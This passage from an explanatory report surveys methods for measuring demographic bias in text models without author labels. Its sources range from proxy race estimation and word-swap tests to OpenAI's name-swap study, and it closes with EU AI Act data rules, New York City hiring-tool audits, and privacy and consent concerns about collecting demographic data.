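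A developer who knows p and q can divide the measured gap by the factor to recover the true gap. This requires a larger sample because the division magnifies random error. When 80% of the guesses are correct, telling accuracies of 90% and 85% apart takes about 1,900 texts per group, instead of the 680 needed if every guess were correct.

Pipal and colleagues measured how much a gap between groups shrinks when a tool guesses each person's race. They compared the shares of Black and White voters in their sample who had registered as Democrats. The true gap was 52.9 percentage points. When they replaced the voters' stated race with each tool's best guess, the gap was between 18.5 and 33.8 points.

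BIRDiE, a statistical method from 2025, came much closer. It estimates race and party together, so a voter's party also helps indicate their race. Using surnames and counties as proxies, it estimated the gap at 54.1 points. The method assumes that a name gives no extra information about the outcome once a person's race and location are known. That seems roughly true of party registration in this sample, but it could be false for a language model's errors, for instance if people with more distinctive names also write in a more distinctive dialect.

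### How wrong guesses can enlarge a gap

The formula fails when the tool's mistakes are related to the outcome. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, give an example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who guesses group from neighbourhood assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B, and measures a gap of 100 percentage points.

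The same thing can happen with text. Suppose 70 of 100 tweets by speakers of a dialect contain typical dialect words, as do 30 of 100 tweets by other people, and a model fails on exactly the tweets with those words. The true gap in failure rates is 40 points, but if software guesses the dialect from the same words, the measured gap is again 100 points. Blodgett and colleagues chose their Twitter users partly by the words they used, so the large gaps they found for parsers may be overstated for the same reason.

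Chen and colleagues also describe a lender that favours group B within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of B and 70% of A in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of B and 20% of A in the poor one. Overall, A's approval rate is 10 points higher than B's, but guessing each person's group from their neighbourhood gives an estimated gap of 46 points.

They propose counting each person partly towards both groups. A resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. Applying this weighting to both lenders gives these gaps:

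| Lender | True gap | Best guess for each person | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours B within each neighbourhood | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

Weighting gives exactly the right gap for the first lender because neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their group. If neighbours from different groups have different chances, the weighted gap can be too large or too small. On about 17 million real mortgage applications, with location as the only proxy for race, using best guesses overstated the gaps and weighting understated them.

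The voters' gap shrank under best guesses while the mortgage applicants' gaps grew, probably because surname has little to do with party among people of the same race, whereas neighbourhood has a lot to do with income and so with getting a loan. A developer should therefore ask whether the proxy could directly affect the model's results, as writing style almost certainly does.

Weighting is useful for comparing how often a text model, such as a hate-speech detector, flags each group. The detector's output depends only on the text, so identical tweets get identical results regardless of who wrote them. If software can estimate the probability of each trait from the whole text, and its estimates are right for the people whose tweets are tested, weighting gives the correct difference in flag rates. It doesn't give the correct difference in error rates, because whether a flag is an error depends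 on what the author meant, and people in different groups can mean different things by the same words.

Dropping the uncertain cases can also bias results. Black voters whom Haiku labeled "Unknown" had an average age of 55.0, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters in the sample. The true difference in average age between White and Black voters was 4.3 years, but using Haiku's labels raised it to about 10.3. Pipal and colleagues attribute 4.4 of the 6 extra years to the missing labels. A careful developer would check whether a model's error rate differs between authors the tool can label and authors it can't, which can be done without knowing anyone's demographic traits.

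### Swapping names and identity words

Researchers can write their own test sentences and change whom they are about, so they don't need to know who wrote an existing text. The Equity Evaluation Corpus, an early example that Kiritchenko and Mohammad built in 2018, has 8,640 English sentences made from a few templates, such as "[Person] feels angry". The person may be "my sister" or "my brother", or have a first name that is common among either African Americans or European Americans. A sentiment model should give both versions of a sentence the same score, so any consistent difference is evidence of bias.

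Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran the sentences through 219 systems that had competed to measure emotion in tweets. Several gave slightly but consistently higher scores for one gender or race. Those systems are long obsolete, but researchers still use the method because it takes few resources, needs no personal data and isolates the effect of a single word.

Tests built from sentence templates can miss bias. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* that predefined patterns have less variety than ordinary language. For example, a model could treat "my sister feels angry" and "my brother feels angry" alike but still react to gender in a long, sarcastic review.

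The tests also use the researchers' own English throughout. Zhang and colleagues illustrate word swaps with the sentence "I am a Black woman, and I love this song" and a counterpart about a White man. Even in this first-person example, the swap changes only the speaker's self-description, not the grammar or other wording.

### Comments labelled for the people they mention

Civil Comments, the collection of public comments used to train BOSS's toxicity models, allows a similar test on real text. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, had people label the comments for toxicity and, for part of the collection, mark whether each comment mentioned groups such as women, Muslims or gay people. A developer can then check, for example, whether a model flags harmless comments as toxic more often when they mention Muslims than when they mention Christians.

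Comparing error rates on labelled comments that mention different groups avoids artificial sentences but gives up the matched pairs that word swaps provide. Comments that mention Muslims may be about different topics from those that mention Christians, and they may be harder to judge. A difference in error rates could therefore come from the topic instead of the word "Muslim". The two methods are useful together because word swaps control the wording and labelled comments supply realistic text.

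Neither identifies the author. Someone who defends Muslims in a comment may not be Muslim, and a Muslim who writes about parking isn't marked as one. In *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) sorted existing tests by the harm they measure. One of their five categories is poor quality of service, which means that a model doesn't perform equally well for different groups. They put the Jigsaw test under disparagement and erasure. They put the gender part of the Equity Evaluation Corpus under quality of service, among other harms, but it compares groups of people mentioned in the sentences, not groups of authors.

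All the tests for sentiment and toxicity models in their main table vary identity words or the names of particular people. A developer who ran them all would learn a lot about how a model treats the people mentioned in a text, but almost nothing about which authors' writing it handles poorly.

### Scoring the worst-served reviewers

If a dataset has author IDs, a developer can score a model separately on each author's texts and see how much the scores differ. Amazon-WILDS does this for product reviews. It is part of *WILDS*, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021 to test models on unfamiliar data. A model learns to predict star ratings from reviews by 1,252 people and is then tested on 75 reviews by each of 1,334 other people. Koh and colleagues report the tenth percentile of accuracy across these reviewers, meaning that one reviewer in ten gets a result that low or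 lower.

DistilBERT, a small language model, was right on 71.9% of reviews on average, but on only 53.8% for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. Some of that gap is due to chance. Even if the model were equally accurate for every reviewer, testing it on 75 reviews from each would produce some low scores, and by a rough calculation the tenth percentile would be about 65%. The remaining 11 points or so reflect real differences between reviewers.

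The gap was hard to close. A training method that gave extra weight to the reviewers with the highest losses scored 53.3%, slightly worse than ordinary training. Yao, Wang and colleagues reached 54.7% in 2022 by training on blends of different reviews. These results come from small models, so they can't be used to estimate how unequally a current model treats reviewers.

A low tenth-percentile score shows that the model serves some reviewers badly, but not who they are. They might be mostly older people, people writing in a second language, or people of every kind whose star ratings don't match their words. The last group would not raise concerns about discrimination. The score can also fail to reflect errors on a small group's reviews. If the group makes up 5% of reviewers and its members are all already in the bottom tenth, the model could get every one of their reviews wrong without changing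 the tenth percentile.

Author IDs still let a developer narrow the search to the people a model serves worst. Reading their reviews may reveal a shared dialect or topic, and asking a few hundred of them about themselves would take much less work than surveying everyone. The 2023 Amazon collection has the user IDs needed for this test, but Zhang's polarity dataset doesn't.

### Training for the worst case

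A developer can also try to protect groups without identifying them. Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss, which is higher when the model assigns more probability to wrong labels. Worst-case training instead lowers the highest average loss that any group of at least a chosen size could have. If that size is a fifth of the data, training lowers the average loss on the fifth of the texts with the highest loss, regardless of who wrote them.

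This method trains the model to reduce the upper limit described at the beginning of this section. If the overall error rate is 10%, the worst possible fifth has an error rate of 50%. Training on error counts would add no new information, because the worst fifth's error rate depends only on the overall error rate. The method uses losses because they also measure how wrong each prediction is.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues introduced a version of worst-case training in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). They were concerned that when a product works badly for a minority, some of its members leave, so the next model trains on even less of their data, which makes the product even worse for those who remain. They proved that ordinary training can widen this performance gap and that their method can limit it. In an experiment with an autocomplete tool for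 tweets in standard and African American English, worst-case training made minority users more satisfied.

But the worst fifth of the texts may not correspond to any group of people. It also contains texts with wrong labels, and a model trained to fit those learns the annotators' mistakes. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues compared several approaches in *Just Train Twice* (2021). Their own method trains a model, finds the texts it got wrong, and trains a second model that gives those texts more weight. The table shows accuracy on Civil Comments, where each group is defined by the people a comment mentions and whether it is toxic.

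| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| Worst-case, without group labels | 92.5% | 60.5% |
| Train twice | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Group labels on all training texts | 88.9% | 69.9% |

Training twice protected the group with the lowest accuracy almost as well as labelling every text by group, with a small loss in average accuracy. But Liu and colleagues still used a smaller set of comments with group labels to choose the method's settings. These methods can reduce how much demographic data a developer needs, but without any group labels, the developer can't tell which settings help the worst-served group or whether the training has helped it at all.

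### OpenAI's name test of ChatGPT

OpenAI ran the most extensive test of this kind on a product in use. ChatGPT can store a user's name and draw on it in later conversations. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the name changes the answers. The researchers took the first message of a real conversation and generated replies for a user with a name such as Mary, then for a user with a name such as John.

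One such message asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT chose each meaning depended on the name. The difference disappeared when "5" was replaced with "some", so a single example is weak evidence.

Eloundou and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of replies from millions of conversations and judge whether the difference within each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. Because replies also vary at random, they subtracted the share of pairs that went against the stereotype from the share that fitted it. If Mary got education projects and John got engineering projects in 30% of pairs, and the reverse happened in 28%, the net rate would be 2%.

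Across random English messages, the net rate for gender was below 0.1%. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. The rates were roughly three to twelve times higher before the final stage of training, in which developers reward a model for better replies. The researchers found no significant differences in the accuracy or clarity of replies between men's and women's names, or between names typical of four racial groups.

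The results for gender are more convincing than those for race, since human raters agreed closely with the language model's ratings on gender but less so on race. The researchers' task-by-task analysis covers only about a third of messages. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about today's ChatGPT. Outsiders can't repeat the study on the same private conversations, but they can apply the method to public collections of chats.

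Unlike the Equity Evaluation Corpus, this test concerns the person who wrote the message. But it covers only one way a chatbot might treat users differently, because Mary and John send the same words. In reality, people in different groups may ask about different things and phrase their questions differently, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses this. ChatGPT could pass the test and still misunderstand more questions from people who write in African American English.

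To find that out, OpenAI would need messages from people whose dialect it knows and a way to judge whether each reply was right. The table shows what each method in this section needs and what a developer can learn from it.

| Method | What it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Limits from the average | Overall error rate and the group's share of texts | The highest and lowest error rates the group could have |
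| Limits from two datasets | A proxy recorded in both, for similar people | A narrower range, occasionally enough to prove a gap |
| Guessed traits | Names, profiles or texts, and a check on how often the guesses are right | An estimate of the gap between authors, which may be too small or too large |
| Word swaps | Template sentences | Whether a model's output changes with the person mentioned |
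| Comments labelled for identities | Annotators to mark who is mentioned | Error rates on real comments about each group |
| Worst-served tenth | Author IDs and many labelled texts per author | How unequally a model serves authors, but not which groups lose out |
| Worst-case training | Ordinary labels, plus some group labels to check the result | Nothing by itself, though it may improve results for the worst-served group |
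| Swapped user names | Real messages and a chatbot that uses names | Whether a name changes the reply to the same message |

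## Law, documentation and objections to collecting demographic data

The people who make a dataset are often the only ones who can ask the text's authors and annotators for demographic information, and asking is easiest during text collection. Researchers have published templates for recording the answers, and EU law sets requirements for the data used to develop some AI systems. Still, few datasets include demographic fields, and some people object to collecting the information at all.

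### Data statements

In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* that every paper introducing an NLP dataset include a data statement, which describes where the text came from and whom it represents. They borrowed the idea from psychology and medicine, where researchers report standard facts about the people they study. Two of the template's nine parts ask for demographic details. Bender and Friedman use the term "speakers" to include people who wrote the text.

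| Field | Authors | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | Yes |
| Gender | Yes | Yes |
| Race or ethnicity | Yes | Yes |
| Native language | Yes | Yes |
| Socioeconomic status | Yes | Yes |
| Number of different people | Yes | No |
| Disordered speech | Yes | No |
| Training in linguistics or another relevant field | No | Yes |

The annotator fields also apply to the people who wrote the labelling guidelines. This is useful for datasets like HateDay, whose labels depend heavily on the guidelines.

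A data statement can help even if most of the demographic fields are unknown. Bender and Friedman wrote an example for the tweets that Waseem and Hovy labelled for racism and sexism. Their statement describes how the collectors searched for contentious terms and then downloaded the timelines of some prolific users of those terms. This gave readers in 2018 a good reason to count the tweets per account. Wiegand and colleagues published their count a year later, and one account had written nearly all the racist tweets.

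Bender and Friedman accept that precise details may be unavailable for text from the web. They suggest giving ranges instead of exact values where privacy is a concern, and asking authors and annotators for permission to publish.

McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024), in *Data Statements*, describe a revised template. They tested the original at an online workshop in 2020, where 38 practitioners from 16 countries worked on statements for 29 datasets. The new version has 15 parts. It keeps both demographic parts and adds others for limitations and ethical review. The accompanying advice is to decide at the start of a project what demographic information to collect, and to leave time for an ethics board to approve it. This advice is partly for dataset makers who see why the information matters but feel uncomfortable handling it. The workshop also showed that researchers in different cultures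 consider different facts sensitive, so a single list of fields may not suit every country.

### Total Error Sheets for platform data

A data statement can describe any language dataset. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (Fröhling, Sen and colleagues, 2023) offers a template specifically for data from online platforms. Its 42 questions draw on survey research, where statisticians list each way a sample can differ from the population. The questions distinguish between the target population, the people on the platform and the people in the dataset. The table shows how the makers of an imaginary set of Persian tweets might answer some of them.

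| Subject of the question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Target population | Everyone who writes Persian online |
| Platform population | A small minority of Iranians, plus Persian speakers abroad |
| Groups that the selection criteria leave out | People who never used the search terms |
| Consent | Nobody asked the authors |
| Annotators | Five paid students at one university |
| Inferred traits | Gender, guessed from first names |
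| Information for adjusting results to the target population | None |

Answering the last question takes more than a general description. Suppose a model is right on 90% of younger people's tweets and 80% of older people's, and that older people wrote 10% of the dataset but will write 30% of the tweets the model processes in use. The test score is 89%, but accuracy in use will be only 87%. A developer can calculate this only if each tweet is labelled with its author's age. Fröhling and colleagues also ask whether such information is inferred or self-reported, because a guessed age could make the adjustment less accurate.

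### How often makers fill in the fields

When Bender and Friedman proposed data statements, they wrote that detailed information about speakers or annotators was "very rare". They also cited surveys of papers from two NLP conferences, in 2009 and 2015, in which 33% to 81% of papers didn't name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

More recent counts are also low. Two of the 15 public Persian datasets record demographic traits, and AtlasNLP found an explicit country for 18.2% of its dataset records, though the true share is probably higher. None of these counts measures how many recent papers include a full data statement, so they may understate how much the templates have helped.

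Documentation templates sometimes go unfinished, as the unanswered questions on the Amazon polarity dataset's card show. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, recommended in 2021 and 2022 that datasets in its dedicated track come with a data statement or similar documentation. But for a dataset of old reviews with no reviewer information, the answer to most of the demographic questions would be "unknown".

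### What the AI Act requires of data

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's web page *Article 10*, training, validation and test data for these systems must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", and must suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

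The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, must also have suitable practices for:

- documenting where the data came from and how people labelled it
- examining it for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination
- preventing or reducing any such biases
- identifying gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and ways to address them

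Article 10 therefore deals with coverage gaps directly. It doesn't require an age or gender column, but a provider without one may struggle to show that it has examined the data properly.

"Sufficiently representative" has no numeric threshold. The data must have appropriate statistical properties for the groups of people the provider intends the system to be used on. A provider could take this to mean either matching the population's proportions (reflection) or including enough data from every group (coverage).

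The requirements apply to high-risk systems, so they don't cover someone who merely publishes a dataset of tweets or a shop that sorts its own product reviews by sentiment. The Act also regulates emotion recognition, but only in systems that use biometric data such as faces or voices, which excludes a classifier that uses only the text of tweets.

Article 10 doesn't apply yet either. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

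### Which traits EU law restricts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits using "special categories" of personal data. According to *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these categories cover a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, genes, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used for identification.

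Age and gender aren't on the list of specially restricted data, so that restriction can't explain why a dataset has no field for them. They are still personal data when they relate to an identifiable person, which means a dataset maker needs a lawful basis for collecting them and must keep them secure. But the same is true of user names and many of the posts.

The GDPR's restriction can explain why some datasets lack fields for ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. But the GDPR allows people to give explicit consent, so a researcher can ask volunteers for this information. The restriction causes the most difficulty for a company that wants to test a product on data from thousands of existing users who never gave such consent.

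### The six conditions in Article 4a

The 2026 regulation added a new Article 4a to the AI Act for such cases. It has been in force since 27 July 2026 and replaces Article 10(5), which gave a similar permission only to providers of high-risk systems. They may use special category data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, if they meet six conditions:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job effectively.
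- (b) Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation).
- (c) Only authorised people can see the data, under confidentiality rules, and the provider documents their access.
- (d) No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- (e) The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
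- (f) The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data wouldn't have been enough.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its hiring tool treats German applicants of Turkish origin fairly. It can test whether a Turkish name lowers an application's score by swapping the names on invented applications, so under condition (a) it probably can't use real data on ethnic origin for that test. Invented applications won't show whether the tool processes these applicants' actual writing incorrectly, so the case for using real data to test that is much stronger.

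Conditions (d) and (e) mean that Article 4a is of little use for public datasets. A company that relies on it can't publish the ethnicity column for other researchers. The company may also have to delete the column after fixing a problem, and collect the information again to check a later version of the tool.

A second paragraph extends the permission to companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The same conditions apply, and the bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

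The paragraph states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. A company with an ordinary sentiment model may therefore use sensitive data to test it for bias if the conditions are met, but the AI Act doesn't require the company to test. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data once Article 10 applies. For now they have only the permission, which lawmakers introduced early so that providers could prepare.

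### Too much access or too little?

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported wider access to sensitive data in principle but wanted tighter limits than the Commission first proposed. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they noted that undetected bias can harm more people than the data processing itself, but objected that the draft had replaced "strictly necessary" with the weaker "necessary". They also asked for examples of systems outside the high-risk list that would justify using sensitive data, and for clarity about whether companies had a duty to test such systems.

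The final law largely follows this advice. It restores "strictly necessary", gives the example of permits and licences, and states that there is no new duty. The authorities had also wanted to restrict the wider permission to cases where the likely harm is serious enough. The law lists the kinds of harm that count but sets no minimum severity.

Digital rights groups remained opposed. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, warns that AI tools can easily re-identify people in pseudonymised data. It also argues that the law could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. In systems that aren't high-risk, it argues, regulators will find misuse harder to spot because most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply to these systems.

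That last concern seems well founded. A company with a low-risk system has to write down why it needs the data, but may never have to show those records to anyone unless a data protection authority investigates. However, banning the data would leave many of these systems untested for ethnic bias, or tested only with guesses about ethnicity based on people's names.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

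New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is narrower and has more specific tests. Employers can't use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

The audits cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the percentage of the group that the tool selects by the percentage for the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool picks 20% of men and 17% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.85. The ratio compares outcomes rather than errors, so it doesn't show whether the tool chose the best candidates from either group.

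The audits don't cover age, so an employer can publish a clean audit of a tool that rejects nearly everyone over 55. EU-style privacy rules wouldn't prevent auditors from checking it, and older applicants have an obvious interest in the results.

Applicants who don't state their sex or ethnicity go into an "unknown" category. The auditor leaves them out of the ratios and reports how many there were, and the city doesn't allow auditors to guess the missing traits. This avoids the errors that proxies introduce, but it can hide a gap, as in this made-up example:

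| Applicants | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stated | 700 of 3,500 (20%) | 700 of 3,500 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Gender unknown | 150 of 1,500 (10%) | 300 of 1,500 (20%) | Not calculated |
| All | 850 of 5,000 (17%) | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 0.85 |

The published summary would show a ratio of 1.00 and 3,000 applicants whose demographics are unknown. A careful reader would at least notice that the ratio excludes 30% of the people the tool assessed.

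Enforcement has been weak, and a law that specifies exactly which groups to compare can still produce few comparisons if hardly anyone checks compliance. An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

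### What practitioners say

People who work with data often say that demographic information isn't part of their job. For *Advancing Data Equity*, Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 people in the US who worked on text or speech datasets, then discussed the results with five of them. About 77% had experience collecting or annotating training data, but only 23% had experience reducing bias in it.

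Seventeen of the 47 said that social demographics and cultural nuances didn't apply to their roles. One explained that "these features weren't included when we applied sentimental analysis". Another hadn't involved diverse communities because the data had usually been collected already. Developers who reuse old reviews or tweets face the same problem.

Almost all the respondents (96%) nevertheless thought that the demographic background of the people who work on a dataset could affect it, so lack of awareness doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Members of the discussion group pointed to costs, short contracts and the risk to a company's reputation if it finds a bias. One former annotator said managers had cared more about speed than quality.

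The sample was small and mostly young, with an average age of 29, and came partly from the researchers' own networks. The questionnaire also dates from late 2023. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that more practitioners are recognising the importance of demographics, but a single survey can't show a change over time.

For an earlier study, *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or in related jobs. The interviewees wanted to test for bias but often lacked the demographic data they felt they needed. Some couldn't see any personal data, while others worked for employers with a legal duty to collect demographic data and check for discrimination. This suggests that clear legal duties can improve access to the data. But Andrus and colleagues don't recommend simply making collection easier, because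 their interviewees also raised hard questions about privacy, consent and who gets to define the categories.

### Gender labels in speech datasets

Speech datasets usually record each speaker's gender, so they are a good test of what happens when dataset makers do ask for demographic information. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) examines six English datasets that researchers use, or could use, to compare how well speech technology works for different groups. The last column gives the share of speakers whose recorded gender identity is transgender, non-binary or similar.

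| Dataset | Speakers | Gender options | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 94,911 | Four categories | 0% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | about 5,567 | Five categories | 1.44% |
| Fairspeech | 593 | Male or female | 0% |
| Edinburgh Accents | 122 | Speakers' own words | 0.82% |
| English Dialects | 120 | Male or female | 0% |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | Male or female | 0% |

The 0.82% in Edinburgh Accents is one person, and the 1.44% in Casual Conversations is about 80 people. If each person counts as one test item, 80 people are enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%, but not a fall of five percentage points. Those 80 people are also split between three categories.

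These figures count only people who chose to disclose. Anyone can contribute to Common Voice, and some of its 94,911 speakers may be transgender or non-binary without having said so. The audit doesn't cover sexual orientation, because the datasets don't record it.

Fairspeech excludes the recordings collected from non-binary people because there were too few, and to avoid showing "skewed results". A few recordings can't support a reliable score, but excluding them removes the group from the dataset entirely and prevents users from combining those recordings with others to get a large enough sample. Publishing them with a warning, if the speakers agreed, would have been more useful.

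Sheppard and colleagues describe four tensions between the usual ways of building datasets and what queer communities may want:

- **Scaling and inclusion.** Common Voice is open to everyone and has 778 times as many speakers as Edinburgh Accents, but no openly transgender or non-binary ones.
- **Efficiency and engagement.** Crowdsourcing is fast, while gaining a community's trust takes time.
- **Access and autonomy.** Researchers value open data, but speakers may want a say in who uses their voices.
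- **Static categories and fluid identities.** Software needs fixed labels, and people don't always fit them.

They compared these datasets with two created by researchers from the queer community, who recruited speakers through social media or word of mouth and let them describe their gender in their own words. These two had only 14 and 20 speakers, so the more careful approach hasn't yet produced enough data for most accuracy comparisons. Voices are harder to anonymise than text, so the tensions may be milder for written datasets.

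### Could the data identify someone?

People can often be identified from a few ordinary facts. Suppose a dataset has 1,500 authors and records their exact age (60 possible values), gender (three), ethnicity (six) and region (20). That allows 21,600 combinations, so many authors will have one that nobody else in the dataset shares. The text itself makes identification easier, because anyone who pastes a public tweet into a search engine may find the account that posted it.

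Coarser fields reduce the risk. Three age bands and three gender options give only nine combinations, with an average of about 167 authors in each. But a band such as "55 and over" groups a 56-year-old office worker with an 86-year-old, who may write quite differently. If an author's text is searchable, a stranger can still use it to find their account, though coarse bands limit what the stranger then learns from the dataset.

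A developer can reduce the risk further by recording traits only for a separate audit set, which is used for testing and never for training. Telling accuracies of 90% and 85% apart takes about 680 texts per group, or about 1,360 for two groups. The Amazon polarity dataset has 3.6 million training reviews, and the developer wouldn't need to know the ages of the people who wrote them. If the people in the audit set agreed to write new text for it, their public posts wouldn't have to be included.

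### Do the categories fit the people?

A form can describe someone inaccurately even when they fill it in themselves. Common Voice lists "transgender" as an alternative to "male" and "female", so a transgender man has to choose between two accurate answers. Sheppard and colleagues warn that rigid options may discourage people from taking part.

A free-text box avoids this, as Edinburgh Accents showed, and dataset makers could also let people tick several options or decline to answer. Researchers still have to group the answers to compare error rates, but they can do so after collecting them, publish their grouping rule and keep the original answers so that others can group them differently. None of this makes small groups large enough to measure. If a dataset has four non-binary authors, nobody can tell how well the model works for non-binary people.

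### Could someone misuse it?

Labels that reveal bias against a group can also help someone build a tool to find its members. Sheppard and colleagues are particularly concerned about software that guesses sexuality or gender identity from a voice. A dataset of posts labelled by religion or ethnicity could similarly help a hostile government identify people. EDRi has the broader worry that using sensitive data will become routine in AI development.

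Dataset makers can restrict who gets their data or how people use it. Meta's licences for Casual Conversations and Fairspeech allow people to evaluate models on the recordings but not to train on them. The researcher behind MAGES, the smaller of the two queer-led datasets, meets anyone who wants the recordings to discuss their plans before releasing the files. This is safer, because a licence can't stop someone who has already downloaded a file from misusing it, but it would be hard to do for thousands of users.

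Under a stricter option, a trusted organisation would keep the data, run developers' models on it and return only the scores for each group. Developers would learn whether their model performed worse for some groups without seeing anyone's text or traits, but they would find it harder to work out why, because they couldn't read the texts the model got wrong.

### Did the authors agree?

Someone who tweets about football hasn't agreed to appear in a test of how well software works for people of their religion. Guessing their religion from their name doesn't solve this and may be worse, since they can't correct a wrong guess or decline to answer.

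Researchers can instead recruit a voluntary panel, as PRISM did, and ask its members for both text and demographic details. Members know what they are agreeing to, and researchers can pay them and let them withdraw. But the people with the most to fear from disclosure are probably the least likely to join.

Consent also depends on what participants get in return. If a company collects sensitive details, finds a gap and does nothing, the participants have taken a risk for no benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite critics who call superficial efforts of this kind "diversity-washing". A company could answer this objection by promising, before it collects any data, to publish each group's scores and say what it will do if one group's scores are much lower.
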